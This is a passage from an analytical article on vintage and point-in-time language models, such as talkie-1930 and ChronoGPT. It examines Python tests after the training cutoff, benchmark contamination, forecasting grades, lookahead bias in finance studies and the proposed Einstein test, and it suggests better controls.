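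Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers internally that the events are false but never expresses this. The first half of that conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Few of the complete openings appear in the training text, but the phrase about the general leaving Longxi appears 40 times and the phrase about conquering the Arabs never appears. An unusual phrase raises perplexity whether or not the event took place. A true but obscure event might well raise it too, and the study doesn't include a group of such events.

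The researchers then looked for expressions of ignorance in the model's answers. These appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions and only 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what one would want. They attribute this to the old texts, in which ministers often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a confident answer, so the model learned the phrase as a polite opening for familiar kinds of question. The difference rests on seven saved versions from a single training run, which are not independent, and Chen and colleagues call it only suggestive.

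The tests were repeated on modern base models in other languages. Four sizes of GPT-2, trained on English web text, expressed uncertainty in about 4% of answers whether or not the question was familiar. Asked to complete a sentence about the population of Mars, the largest wrote "6.6 billion people". Three Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and web text, expressed uncertainty in at most 0.7% of answers. How often a model hedges therefore seems to depend on how common hedging is in its training text, but none of these models hedged more on unfamiliar questions.

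That is some evidence that the failure comes from language modelling in general and not from web text. But the models differ in language and size as well as in text, and the tests were small, with only five familiar and five unfamiliar questions in Japanese. The researchers also measured doubt by counting set phrases, which would miss doubt expressed in other words. The largest model had 1.56 billion parameters, so their claim that larger models would probably behave the same way is a guess. Talkie and its twin would allow a stronger test, since both write English and have 13 billion parameters. The questions would have to be about things unfamiliar to both, such as invented towns or people, because television would be unfamiliar only to talkie.

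## Solving tasks that did not exist when the texts were written

Talkie's ignorance of everything after 1930 is also useful. If the model can solve a kind of problem that nobody had in 1930, it is hard to see how it could be repeating an answer from its training text. The argument runs as follows:

1. The task appeared only after the model's cutoff.
2. The training text contains nothing from after the cutoff.
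3. So a model that solves the task cannot be recalling the solution, and must be generalising from what it learned about other things.

Levine and colleagues tried this with Python, a programming language first released in 1991.

### Why the same test is unclear for a modern model

Developers try to remove test questions from training text, usually by searching for long runs of matching words or characters. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for test material that such searches miss. They call a training document a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the document's problem is enough to solve the question, however different the wording. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found a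 training document with a function that does this by a different method.

A search of Olmo 3's training data, which its developers publish, covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data. It found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filtering methods tested caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

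The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the other half. Fine-tuning on documents that were similar but not duplicates made little difference. The score on another set of mystery puzzles did not rise, which suggests that the model got better at MuSR rather than at reasoning. But Olmo 3 scores close to chance on those puzzles, so its score might not have risen even if its reasoning had improved.

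The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of four duplicates of a question per 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than copies fine-tuned without duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap came from the copy without duplicates getting worse late in training.

*The Contamination Paradox*, however, cites work by Bordt and colleagues (2025) in which leaked test questions had little or no effect on models trained on very large amounts of text, as leading models are. Spiesberger and colleagues claim only that duplicates may account for part of the progress on benchmarks.

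One of their results shows how hard it can be to tell contamination from learning. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of MBPP problems also raised its score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Because the model had been trained on a vast number of programs, it is difficult to say whether it became a better programmer or the two benchmarks have similar problems. Texts from before 1931 contain no Python programs, so a model trained only on them should not present this difficulty.

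### The programming test

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 short problems. Each gives the opening line of a Python function and describes what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer checks the result by running it on test inputs, so no human or language model has to judge the answers.

Levine and colleagues gave HumanEval to pairs of models at several sizes. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but one had trained on pre-1931 text and the other on the web. Each prompt included several randomly chosen Python functions as in-context examples, and the vintage models had to learn Python from these. According to the model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, talkie-1930 can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is probably enough for about ten short functions and the problem itself.

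Levine and colleagues gave each model 100 attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Their chart covers training compute from about $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ operations. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, which had seen code on the web, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All of the vintage models' correct solutions were one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to example programs. Levine and colleagues say the ability has a long way to go before it is notable.

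The modern models in this test were not good at programming either. The chart's scale stops at 25%, so they seem to have solved at most about a quarter of the problems, even with 100 attempts at each. By comparison, Olmo 3 averaged 55.3% on single attempts before any fine-tuning on duplicates.

### Why 100 attempts is generous

The measure is called pass@100. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

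$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance per attempt | Chance in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% |

A model that fails 99 times out of 100 will therefore usually get credit for the problem.

A benchmark's pass@100 is the average of this quantity over all its problems, and very different models can have the same average. A model that always solves 16 of the 164 problems and never solves the others has a pass@100 of about 10%. So does a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, even though it almost never writes a working program. Reporting pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts, alongside pass@100 would distinguish the two models.

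In an early experiment, it makes sense to allow more than one attempt at each problem. At pass@1, the smaller vintage models might all score close to zero, which would hide a slow improvement with scale. A model can't easily produce a working program by typing random characters, but luck becomes a serious worry when a correct program is only a small change away from one already in the prompt.

### The cipher problem

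Levine and colleagues' most striking example involves a cipher that replaces each letter with the one five places later in the alphabet. The letter "a" becomes "f", and "z" wraps around to "e". If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, encoding and decoding are

$$E(x)=(x+5)\bmod 26,\qquad D(y)=(y-5)\bmod 26,$$

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The HumanEval problem itself includes a working encoder and asks for the decoder. The central part of the encoder is

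`chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

Here `ord` converts a character to a number, `chr` converts it back, and `%` gives the remainder. Talkie answered correctly by copying the encoder and changing `+ 5` to `- 5`. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

It might, but a program with no understanding at all could do the same. Suppose the program copies the encoder, picks one of the four arithmetic operators in that line, and replaces it with one of Python's six other common ones. That makes 24 possible edits, and only one of them gives a working decoder. In 100 random attempts, the program would find it with probability

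$$1-\left(\frac{23}{24}\right)^{100}\approx0.986.$$

Random editing would produce the minus sign in about four attempts out of 100, so getting at least one success in 100 is weak evidence that talkie understood the problem. The number of successes would be much better evidence, but Levine and colleagues don't report it. If talkie produced the minus sign in forty attempts, it must have used information in the prompt to choose that edit.

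The model could still be relying on a superficial clue, such as the word "decoded" in the description. A researcher could check by keeping the encoder and changing the request, for example to a function that applies the cipher twice, which needs `+ 10`. If talkie writes a minus sign for decoding and `+ 10` for double encoding, it is using the description to choose the edit. If it writes a minus sign for every request, it has probably learned only that the second function in a pair tends to differ from the first.

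The answer also worked partly by luck. Subtracting 5 from any of the first five letters gives a negative number, and Python's remainder for a negative number is positive here. In C, the same formula would fail on those letters. Talkie probably produced the line without accounting for how Python treats negative numbers.

### A baseline that only edits

The same check could cover the whole benchmark. For each problem, a simple program would take the functions in the prompt, rename their variables to fit the new problem, make small random edits and submit 100 versions. The program's score would show how much of the vintage models' success is possible without understanding the task.

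This baseline would also help to explain the improvement with scale, because the editing program's score doesn't depend on model size. If the larger vintage models clearly beat it and the smaller ones do not, the larger ones have learned something about choosing or writing programs. If none of them beats it, the improvement may only mean that larger models copy more accurately and make fewer punctuation mistakes.

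Other controls could use the models themselves:

- Replace the description of each problem with one from another problem. A model that relies on the description should then do much worse.
- Leave out every example that is only a few edits away from a correct answer.
- Give no examples at all. A vintage model that writes valid Python in that condition has almost certainly seen some in training.

### Old ideas in a new notation

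The easiest Python problems rely on ideas much older than Python. People have added numbers for thousands of years, and the Romans used letter-shifting ciphers. Gauss published a systematic account of arithmetic with remainders in 1801, and Boole turned logic into a kind of algebra in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1843, Ada Lovelace even published a program of sorts, step-by-step instructions for Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine. Talkie's corpus could well contain all of this.

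An old book on secret writing might tell the reader to decipher a message by counting back five letters. By the standard of Spiesberger and colleagues, that instruction is close to a semantic duplicate of the cipher problem and lacks only the notation. So the only part of the task that appeared after 1930 is writing the answer in Python, not working it out.

The result is still interesting, because expressing a familiar procedure in an unfamiliar notation is a kind of generalisation, and it is probably how a person from 1930 would start learning to program. But it is a smaller step than the phrase "a model with no knowledge of computers learns to code" suggests. Testing a larger step would require problems whose solutions depend on ideas developed after 1930, and a historian of mathematics or computing would need to choose them.

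It can be hard to tell where a model's idea came from. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested whether small models based on the GPT-2 architecture could generalise to zero in arithmetic. Models pretrained on language learned new mathematical concepts, including zero, faster. The paper leaves open whether the models carried over a word such as "nothing" from ordinary language, which would have given them some of the concept before they encountered the number.

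### Could leaked text explain it?

Talkie's corpus contains some text from after 1930, but knowing about Roosevelt or the United Nations doesn't help a model write Python. The leaks that matter here are documents that contain code or explain how to program, and those should be much rarer than documents that mention the Second World War. A small leak therefore weakens the argument less here than it would in a test of forecasting.

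Code could still get into the training data. A 1970s volume of a long-running journal could have been included under the wrong date. Luo and colleagues also had to remove fragments of HTML, the markup language of web pages, from all their sources. HTML is not Python, but it might give a model some practice with brackets and symbols that old books rarely use.

Leakage could even produce an improvement with scale, because developers usually train larger models on more text, and more text from the same corpus means more leaked pages. Levine and colleagues could check for leakage by searching their corpus for common programming terms and for lines that begin with `def`, the word that opens a Python function. The test with no examples would be a second check, and outsiders can run it on the released model.

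### What a failure means

The writer Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, points out that a smart person from the 1930s could easily learn Python. His answer to whether a language model from the same period can do so is "no, it can't, not really". That fairly describes talkie's performance in this test, but there are several possible reasons why it did so badly.

The explanation that would matter most for AI research is that language models generalise poorly beyond the kinds of text they have read. But talkie also learned from badly transcribed pages, which make training less effective. It is small by current standards, and its scores were still rising with scale. It may also split code into awkward tokens, since brackets, underscores and indented lines are uncommon in old print.

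The comparison with modern models does not separate these explanations, because the web text they were trained on contains code. Their lead on HumanEval includes the benefit of having seen Python before, which the experiment was meant to exclude. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on web text filtered to remove code and discussion of programming. The filter would miss some of it, but any remaining gap would better reflect the quality and subject matter of the old text.

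The method of teaching probably matters too. Sloan's visitor from the 1930s would have a textbook, months of practice and a computer that reports errors, whereas Talkie had a few functions and no explanation of what the symbols mean. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) studied how to teach modern models two programming languages that were missing from their training data, Gleam and MoonBit. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context examples, and further pretraining on code files and documentation worked better than fine-tuning. On MoonBit versions of HumanEval problems, an 8-billion-parameter model with further pretraining scored 36.8, about the same as the 34.8 of a fine-tuned model four times its size.

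Those models already knew other programming languages, so they had a much easier task than talkie. But if they learned better from training than from examples in a prompt, talkie's poor result with examples is a bad guide to what it could learn from proper training.

### Fine-tuning talkie on code

The developer ricdomolm has since fine-tuned talkie's base model, in *talkie-1930-coder*, on 100,000 records of software repair from a dataset called SWE-smith. Each record shows an AI agent working through a bug step by step by reading files, running commands and editing code. The developer gave talkie's modern twin the same training in *talkie-web-coder*.

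The models attempted 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. For each task, a model has to find the relevant code and change it so that the project's tests pass, which is far harder than writing a short function. The score is pass@1, so the models had one attempt per task in each run.

| Starting model | Tasks solved in each run | Average | Score |
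|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 20.0 | 4.48% |
| Modern twin | 31, 23, 23 | 25.7 | 5.75% |

The vintage model reached 78% of its twin's score. The difference between them is 5.7 tasks, and it could easily be chance. Using the standard deviations of the runs, 3.08 and 4.62 tasks, the difference divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{25.7-20.0}{\sqrt{3.08^2/5+4.62^2/3}}\approx1.9.$$

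With only five runs of one model and three of the other, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time if the two models were equally good. Repeated runs also don't measure variation between training runs, because each score comes from a single fine-tuned model.

At first, this result looks much more impressive than the one on HumanEval. A model trained on almost nothing written after 1930 learned to fix a few real bugs in modern software nearly as well as a model trained on the web. This suggests that training on old printed texts is reasonable preparation for learning to program, given enough teaching material.

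But after fine-tuning on many Python programs, the model is no longer vintage with respect to code, and its successes may depend on semantic duplicates in the same way as Olmo 3's. This affects both models equally and should not bias the comparison between them, but it means that the 4.48% is not evidence of generalisation from text written in 1930 or earlier to Python.

Both scores are also so low that a difference between the models would be hard to detect. The models may have solved only the easiest tasks, where any competent reader of the training records would succeed. They also had to handle training records of up to 65,536 tokens, 32 times talkie's original limit. The *mini-coder* project fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, on 400,000 records of the same kind, and reports that the tuned model matched the much larger gpt-oss-120b on this type of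 test. Qwen's earlier training presumably included far more code than talkie's or its twin's.

The most important missing control is a model with no pretraining. The mini-coder records average nearly 14,000 tokens each, so if ricdomolm's are of similar length, fine-tuning supplied more than a billion tokens. That may be enough to teach some of the skill from scratch. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes models that were trained on mathematics or code without any pretraining on general text and still produced coherent, readable reasoning about contest problems. If a 13-billion-parameter model with random starting values also solved about 20 of the 446 tasks, then pretraining on old books or the web would not explain the result.

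The amount of fine-tuning should also vary. Suppose a researcher trained copies of talkie, its twin and an untrained model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records. If talkie needed a tenth as many records as the untrained model to reach the same score, that would directly measure how much old text helps a model learn a modern skill. An easier test than SWE-bench would suit this experiment better, because a model trained on 1,000 records would probably solve none of SWE-bench's tasks.

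A further test could measure whether fine-tuning on one skill improves another. The models without pretraining that were trained on mathematics failed at programming, and vice versa. If fine-tuning talkie only on code also improved its contest mathematics, while the same fine-tuning did not do so for a model without pretraining, then talkie's pretraining on pre-1931 text must have contributed something more general than familiarity with English. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, or a comparison of talkie and its twin after fine-tuning on mathematics.

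## Predicting events after the cutoff

Even a small amount of post-cutoff text in the training data can spoil a forecasting test. Most published forecasting results come from point-in-time models, whose recent training text is plentiful and easier to date.

### Backtesting with a model that stops in 2019

*Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares language models with trading rules. A rule such as "buy any company priced at less than ten times last year's earnings" contains no information about later events, so anyone can test it on old figures. A language model can't forget what it has read, just as a human trader can't forget the result of the 2016 Brexit vote. FutureSearch must therefore either test its forecasters on the few months since a current model's cutoff or use an older, weaker model.

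The model with a 2019 cutoff that Evans proposed would extend those months to years. He left the details of his pandemic test open, but it could run like this:

1. Take a model with a 2019 cutoff and collect documents from 2020 in the order in which they appeared.
2. Give the model the documents published by 1 February 2020. Ask for the probability that, for example, more than 100,000 Americans will have died of the new disease by 1 August.
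3. Record the answer, add February's documents, and ask again on 1 March.
4. Continue through the year, then grade all the answers against what happened.

Asking a question about a pandemic only once, in 2019, would mostly test whether the model had learned how often pandemics occur. Repeating the question as evidence arrives tests how well the model updates its forecast, and a researcher could run two forecasting methods on the same model to compare how well each one updates.

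Leakage can also occur in step 2, through the documents. FutureSearch warns that limiting a search engine to pages from before a given date is not enough, because publishers update old pages and later events can affect which results appear. The company instead saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question while the outcome is still unknown.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses existing monthly copies of public Reddit posts. Its archive holds about 18.3 million posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each question has a fixed past date $t_0$, and every search returns only posts created before that date. The questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, so the market price at $t_0$ provides a human forecast for comparison. Evans's test needs an archive like this to limit what a model can look up, as well as a vintage cutoff to limit what it learned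 in training.

### Grading a probability

A forecast that someone can grade has a question with a clear answer, a deadline and a probability stated in advance. The usual grade is the Brier score,

$$B=(\hat p-y)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table grades two invented models on questions asked at the end of 1930.

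| Will this happen by the end of 1935? | Outcome | Model A | Score | Model B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain leaves the gold standard | yes | 40% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.81 |
| The United States repeals Prohibition | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| France and Germany go to war | no | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.27 |

Both models give the correct outcome a probability above 50% on two of the three questions. Model B still scores worse than it would have by answering 50% every time, because it gave such a high probability to the wrong outcome on the gold standard question.

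The score also rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. The term $q(1-q)$ is the part that no forecaster can avoid.

Ye and colleagues graded nine open-weight models this way, with $t_0$ set to the day before each market closed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.234 without the archive, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 0.179 with it. Searching the archive improved the scores of eight of the nine models, but it made forecasts worse where the posts contained only speculation.

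### Why surprisal is not a forecast

The surprisal curves for talkie and TypewriterLM are sometimes described as measuring how well a model anticipates the future. But the sentence "Britain abandons the gold standard." is 35 bytes long, and at 1.6 bits per byte its probability is

$$2^{-1.6\times35}=2^{-56}\approx1.4\times10^{-17}.$$

Most of the 56 bits of surprisal come from the choice of subject and words, since the text could have been about cricket or could have said "goes off gold". The figure therefore isn't the model's estimate of the chance that Britain would leave the gold standard. "Britain keeps the gold standard." might well be just as improbable. A low surprisal shows that a description resembles the training text, but we can't tell which outcome the model gave a higher probability without comparing it with the alternatives.

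A base model can still give a usable forecast if the prompt asks a yes-or-no question and the researcher compares the two answers:

$$\hat p=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

Some models favour "yes" whatever the question, so the raw figure needs correcting. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) had this problem when they used language models to interpret central-bank documents. They repeated each prompt with the document replaced by "N/A" and subtracted the resulting score from the original. They also asked each question in three wordings and discarded the reading if the three answers disagreed in direction.

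### What talkie expects

The conversational version of talkie guessed in a chat that a second world war was unlikely. The Decoder quotes its reason, that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The flashpoints it listed included China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy attacked Yugoslavia in 1941, so the list could be read as foresight, even though the model predicted peace. Nobody can settle whether the forecast was good, because it gave no probability or deadline.

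When asked about 2026, talkie predicted that Europe would have a billion people, about a third too many, and that steamships would link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. These predictions look more like an imitation of older writing about the future than a forecast made in 1930. This fits with the dates Breen's copies of talkie gave for the present, which were usually in the mid-nineteenth century.

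A researcher could turn the war question into a forecast by asking the base model whether at least two of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union would be at war with each other by a given date. Repeating the question with a deadline in each year from 1932 to 1960 would keep the wording from reflecting the researcher's knowledge that war began in 1939. The result would still be suspect, because some information about the war leaked into talkie's training data.

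### The point-in-time families

Four families of generative models have cutoffs in recent decades. Drinkall and colleagues built Time Machine GPT for uses such as forecasting time series. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoGPT and an encoder for the same years, ChronoBERT. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the family of that name. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) introduced the largest of the four, usually abbreviated to PIT.

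| Family | Cutoffs | Largest model | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Machine GPT | yearly, 2011–2022 | size of the smallest GPT-2 | news and old versions of Wikipedia |
| ChronoGPT | yearly, 1999–2024 | 1.5B | 7B tokens up to 1999, then 65B more |
| DatedGPT | yearly, 2013–2024 | 1.3B | about 100B tokens per model |
| PIT | monthly, 2013–2024 | 4B | 1 trillion tokens |

The usual task is to predict a company's share price from its news. He and colleagues took each company's headlines for a day and had a language model convert them into a list of numbers. A regression, fitted only on earlier months, turned those numbers into a predicted return for the next trading day. An imaginary fund then bought the tenth of shares with the best predictions and bet against the worst tenth. They measured its success from 2008 to 2023 by the Sharpe ratio,

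$$S=\sqrt{252}\,\frac{\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average daily return, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and 252 is roughly the number of trading days in a year. A ratio above 1 is good for a real fund. Trading this often is expensive, so the much higher ratios in these studies are useful mainly for comparing models.

In their March 2025 draft, He and colleagues report that ChronoBERT reached 4.80 and the much larger Llama 3.1, whose training data extended past the test period's outcomes, reached 4.90. They conclude that lookahead bias in this task is modest. That is plausible, but the models differ too much for their similar scores to isolate the bias. Llama might have gained from memorized outcomes and lost as much because it was less suited to the regression.

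In the same draft, StoriesLM scored 3.42 on news from 2008 to 2023 despite its 1963 cutoff. Its training data contained nothing about subprime mortgages, but the regression was fitted to recent prices to identify which kinds of headline preceded gains. Much of the forecasting in this design therefore happens outside the language model.

### How much accuracy survived

Yan and colleagues asked models directly, without a regression to turn text into predictions, whether news was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The models rated 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024. For each year's headlines, the researchers used the version with a cutoff at the end of the previous year. They then had the 2024 version, which could draw on later text, rate the headlines from all the years, and compared the Sharpe ratios.

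| Model | Without lookahead | 2024 version | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT, base | 3.37 | 3.52 | 96% |
| DatedGPT, conversational | 3.20 | 3.65 | 88% |
| DatedGPT, base | 0.78 | 1.27 | 61% |
| PIT, conversational | 0.86 | 1.46 | 59% |
| ChronoGPT, conversational | 0.59 | 1.22 | 48% |

The two models that did the task well kept nearly all of their performance. The low percentages come from models that did it badly, and their small ratios are unreliable because, with eleven years of data, each ratio has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6. Kelly and colleagues likewise report that portfolios built with their models perform similarly to those built with models that had read later text.

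*DatedGPT* also reports a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points), which is easy to mistake for the overall gain. It comes from a regression of the next day's return $r$ on two ratings of the same headlines. Leaving out terms for the company and the date, it is

$$r=\beta_1 s^{f}+\beta_2\,(s^{b}-s^{f})+\varepsilon,$$

where $s^f$ is the rating without lookahead and $s^b$ is the 2024 version's rating. The premium is the change in return that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in the disagreement between them. In the simpler comparison, where each rating predicts returns alone, the effect of a one-standard-deviation change rose only from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points.

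Yan and colleagues take the positive $\beta_2$ as a sign of lookahead bias, but it could be positive even if neither model's training data included the outcome. Collecting the terms in $s^b$ shows that $\beta_2$ is the weight on the 2024 version's rating when both ratings are in the regression, and two imperfect ratings of a headline usually predict better than one. Yan and colleagues argue that later versions aren't simply better trained, but this doesn't rule out a gain from combining two ratings. Running the same regression on 2017 headlines with the 2015 and 2016 versions would be a useful control, because neither version's training data could include the outcomes.

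*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* gives a lower figure, concluding that at least 54% of the predictability persists without leakage. Its conversational ChronoGPT had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a modern model. The modern models in the comparison had up to twice as many parameters and far more training text, which probably explains part of the gap.

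Researchers can also use old commercial models as they are. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, treat twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 as summaries of what the public could have read by each date. They find that the models' outputs are associated with later company results and share returns, even after accounting for standard valuation measures. This approach gives researchers far more capable models, but only for the last few years.

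These results all concern a fairly narrow kind of prediction. To rate "profits fall short of expectations" as bad news, a model needs to understand English and a little business, and knowing what happened later helps less. Memory of later events should matter more when the model has to predict an outcome directly. For example, *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) found lookahead bias when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies.

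### Questions chosen with hindsight

Even if a model has seen nothing from after its cutoff, the test can be biased if the tester's knowledge of the outcome shaped the questions. The questions about the gold standard and Prohibition come to mind today because the events they ask about happened. The *New York Times* events that Levine and colleagues used are an extreme case, since all of them happened. If someone turned them into yes-or-no questions about whether each event would happen, a model that always answered 99% would get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

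People write Polymarket's questions before the answers are known, but selecting among them afterwards can reintroduce hindsight. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 markets that had resolved to yes or no. They had a language model judge how strongly the Reddit posts supported the correct outcome, and kept only the markets with strong support. A real forecaster can't tell in advance which questions have evidence pointing to the right answer, so the test is probably easier than real forecasting.

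They then balanced the outcomes, reducing the share of "no" answers from 83% in the original pool to 51% in the final 216 markets. This stops a model from scoring well by always saying no, but it also changes what the scores mean. A forecaster who knew only that 17% of such events happen, and answered 17% every time, would score 0.14 on the original pool and 0.35 on the balanced one. A score of 0.14 beats every figure reported here for Qwen3, while 0.35 is worse than answering 50% every time. It is therefore safer to use the scores to compare models on the same 216 markets than to claim how well a model forecasts in general.

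The remedy is to choose questions by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues ask the same question about every quarter's GDP. For a model that stops in 1930, a researcher could ask about every seat contested in the 1932 congressional elections, or whether each foreign bond listed in a newspaper on one day would default. Researchers should choose the evidence the same way. In the pandemic test, the model should receive whole newspapers from January 2020, because a researcher who picked out the articles about Wuhan would already have done the hardest part of the forecast.

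### History ran only once

If a model gives a war a 10% chance and the war happens, the model may have been wrong, or the world may have been unlucky. Only a large number of forecasts can separate the two, and they have to be reasonably independent. If $n$ scores all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A hundred questions about 1931 to 1935 with a correlation of 0.1, because the Depression affected nearly all of them, are worth about nine. A million would be worth ten.

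Arunkumar and colleagues tested how serious this is for economic forecasts. They fed language models' readings of Federal Reserve documents into a program that estimated current GDP growth, for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024. When the program used models whose training data could have included the outcomes, its typical error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with ChronoGPT versions whose data could not. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% to 13% or more. With 2021 left out, all eight of these models did worse than ChronoGPT, but with 2020 left out, none did. The program also predicted GDP growth no better than the running average of past growth, so it had little forecasting skill that memorized outcomes could improve.

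A simpler test showed another problem. It gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether growth exceeded 2%. The score was the probability that a model ranked a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing would score 50%. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 60% on quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have read about. General associations with dates can produce such a score without any insight into the economy. A vintage model therefore has to beat a stronger baseline than chance, such as a rule that next year will resemble this year.

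Daily share prices avoid much of the problem of luck because there are tens of thousands of them. For rarer events, the best remedy is to spread the questions over several periods, which is possible with a family of models that have successive cutoffs. Ranke-4B's cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946, would allow one set of questions before the First World War and others between the wars. Comparing two methods on the same questions, as Evans wanted, also helps because some of the luck then affects both equally.

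### What a small model's failure means

The ChronoGPT paper on instruction tuning tested whether each model could name the next president. The prompt listed three presidents and left the fourth blank. Models trained only on text from before each election got none of the five right, answering Bill Clinton for 2000 and "John F." for 2016. The paper reasonably treats this as evidence that no later text had leaked into training, but it is also a failure to forecast the elections.

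The scoring was harsh because it counted only the most probable next words. A shrewd observer in 2000 who gave Al Gore a 50% chance and George W. Bush 45% would have scored zero, even though the Brier score for the Bush forecast would have been 0.30, which is respectable for such a close race. But such an observer would not have expected a third term for Clinton, which the Constitution forbids. The model was probably continuing a list of names rather than forecasting the election.

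Larger models might do better. In a July 2025 draft, He and colleagues report that language understanding improved consistently as they enlarged ChronoGPT from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Kelly and colleagues say that scale narrows the gap with unrestricted models. Lazaridou and colleagues found that size alone did not stop models from getting worse at predicting text written longer after their cutoff. Their finding is about surprisal, though, and a model could be bad at guessing new names and phrases but good at judging whether a government will fall.

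Factors other than size can also cause a poor result. In the headline test, the base version of PIT scored 3.37 and its conversational version 0.86, although both have 4 billion parameters. Before attributing a failure to a model's size or its training text, a researcher should try several ways of getting the forecast from it. A success is easier to interpret if leakage can't explain it, because it shows that a model of that size is enough.

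### Forecasts from before 1950

For models with cutoffs before 1950, the published evidence consists mostly of surprisal curves and conversations. Nobody seems to have published graded probability forecasts from talkie, TypewriterLM or Ranke-4B. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens for events further in the future, but so far they have reported only a surprisal curve.

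A first test of talkie could compare its state-by-state forecasts of the 1932 presidential election with two baselines, each state's 1928 result and the betting odds that newspapers printed at the time. The national result is unusable because talkie already identifies Roosevelt as president, and this information would help even its state forecasts. Dividend payments by minor railways or harvests in single counties would be safer, because the few later books that leaked into the training data are unlikely to mention them. There are thousands of such questions, and nobody chose them because of how they turned out.

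## Reinventing later discoveries

Researchers could test whether a vintage model can make later discoveries, as well as predict later events. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind, often called the Einstein test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could "independently derive a physical breakthrough" comparable to general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he added, meaning artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. The newspaper is Korean, so the quotations may not be his exact English words.

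### What the 1911 cutoff leaves to discover

General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass and energy curve space and time. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) dates the theory's first idea to 1907, four years before Hassabis's cutoff. Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects (the equivalence principle). He published the principle in a German review article, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends starlight. A model trained on German physics up to 1911 could therefore have read the principle. Testing whether a model can propose it requires a cutoff before 1907.

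A 1911 model would still have to describe gravity as curvature and find the right equations. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model could plausibly derive the equations if given Einstein's assumptions, but that proposing those assumptions is harder.

A model's derivation of general relativity would be hard to grade. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the final equations, then rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations conflicted with Newton's law in weak gravity. A grader looking only for the equations of 1915 would fail a model that made the same progress.

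It would be fairer to check a model's theory against measurements. Astronomers before 1911 knew that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In general relativity, the extra turn per orbit is

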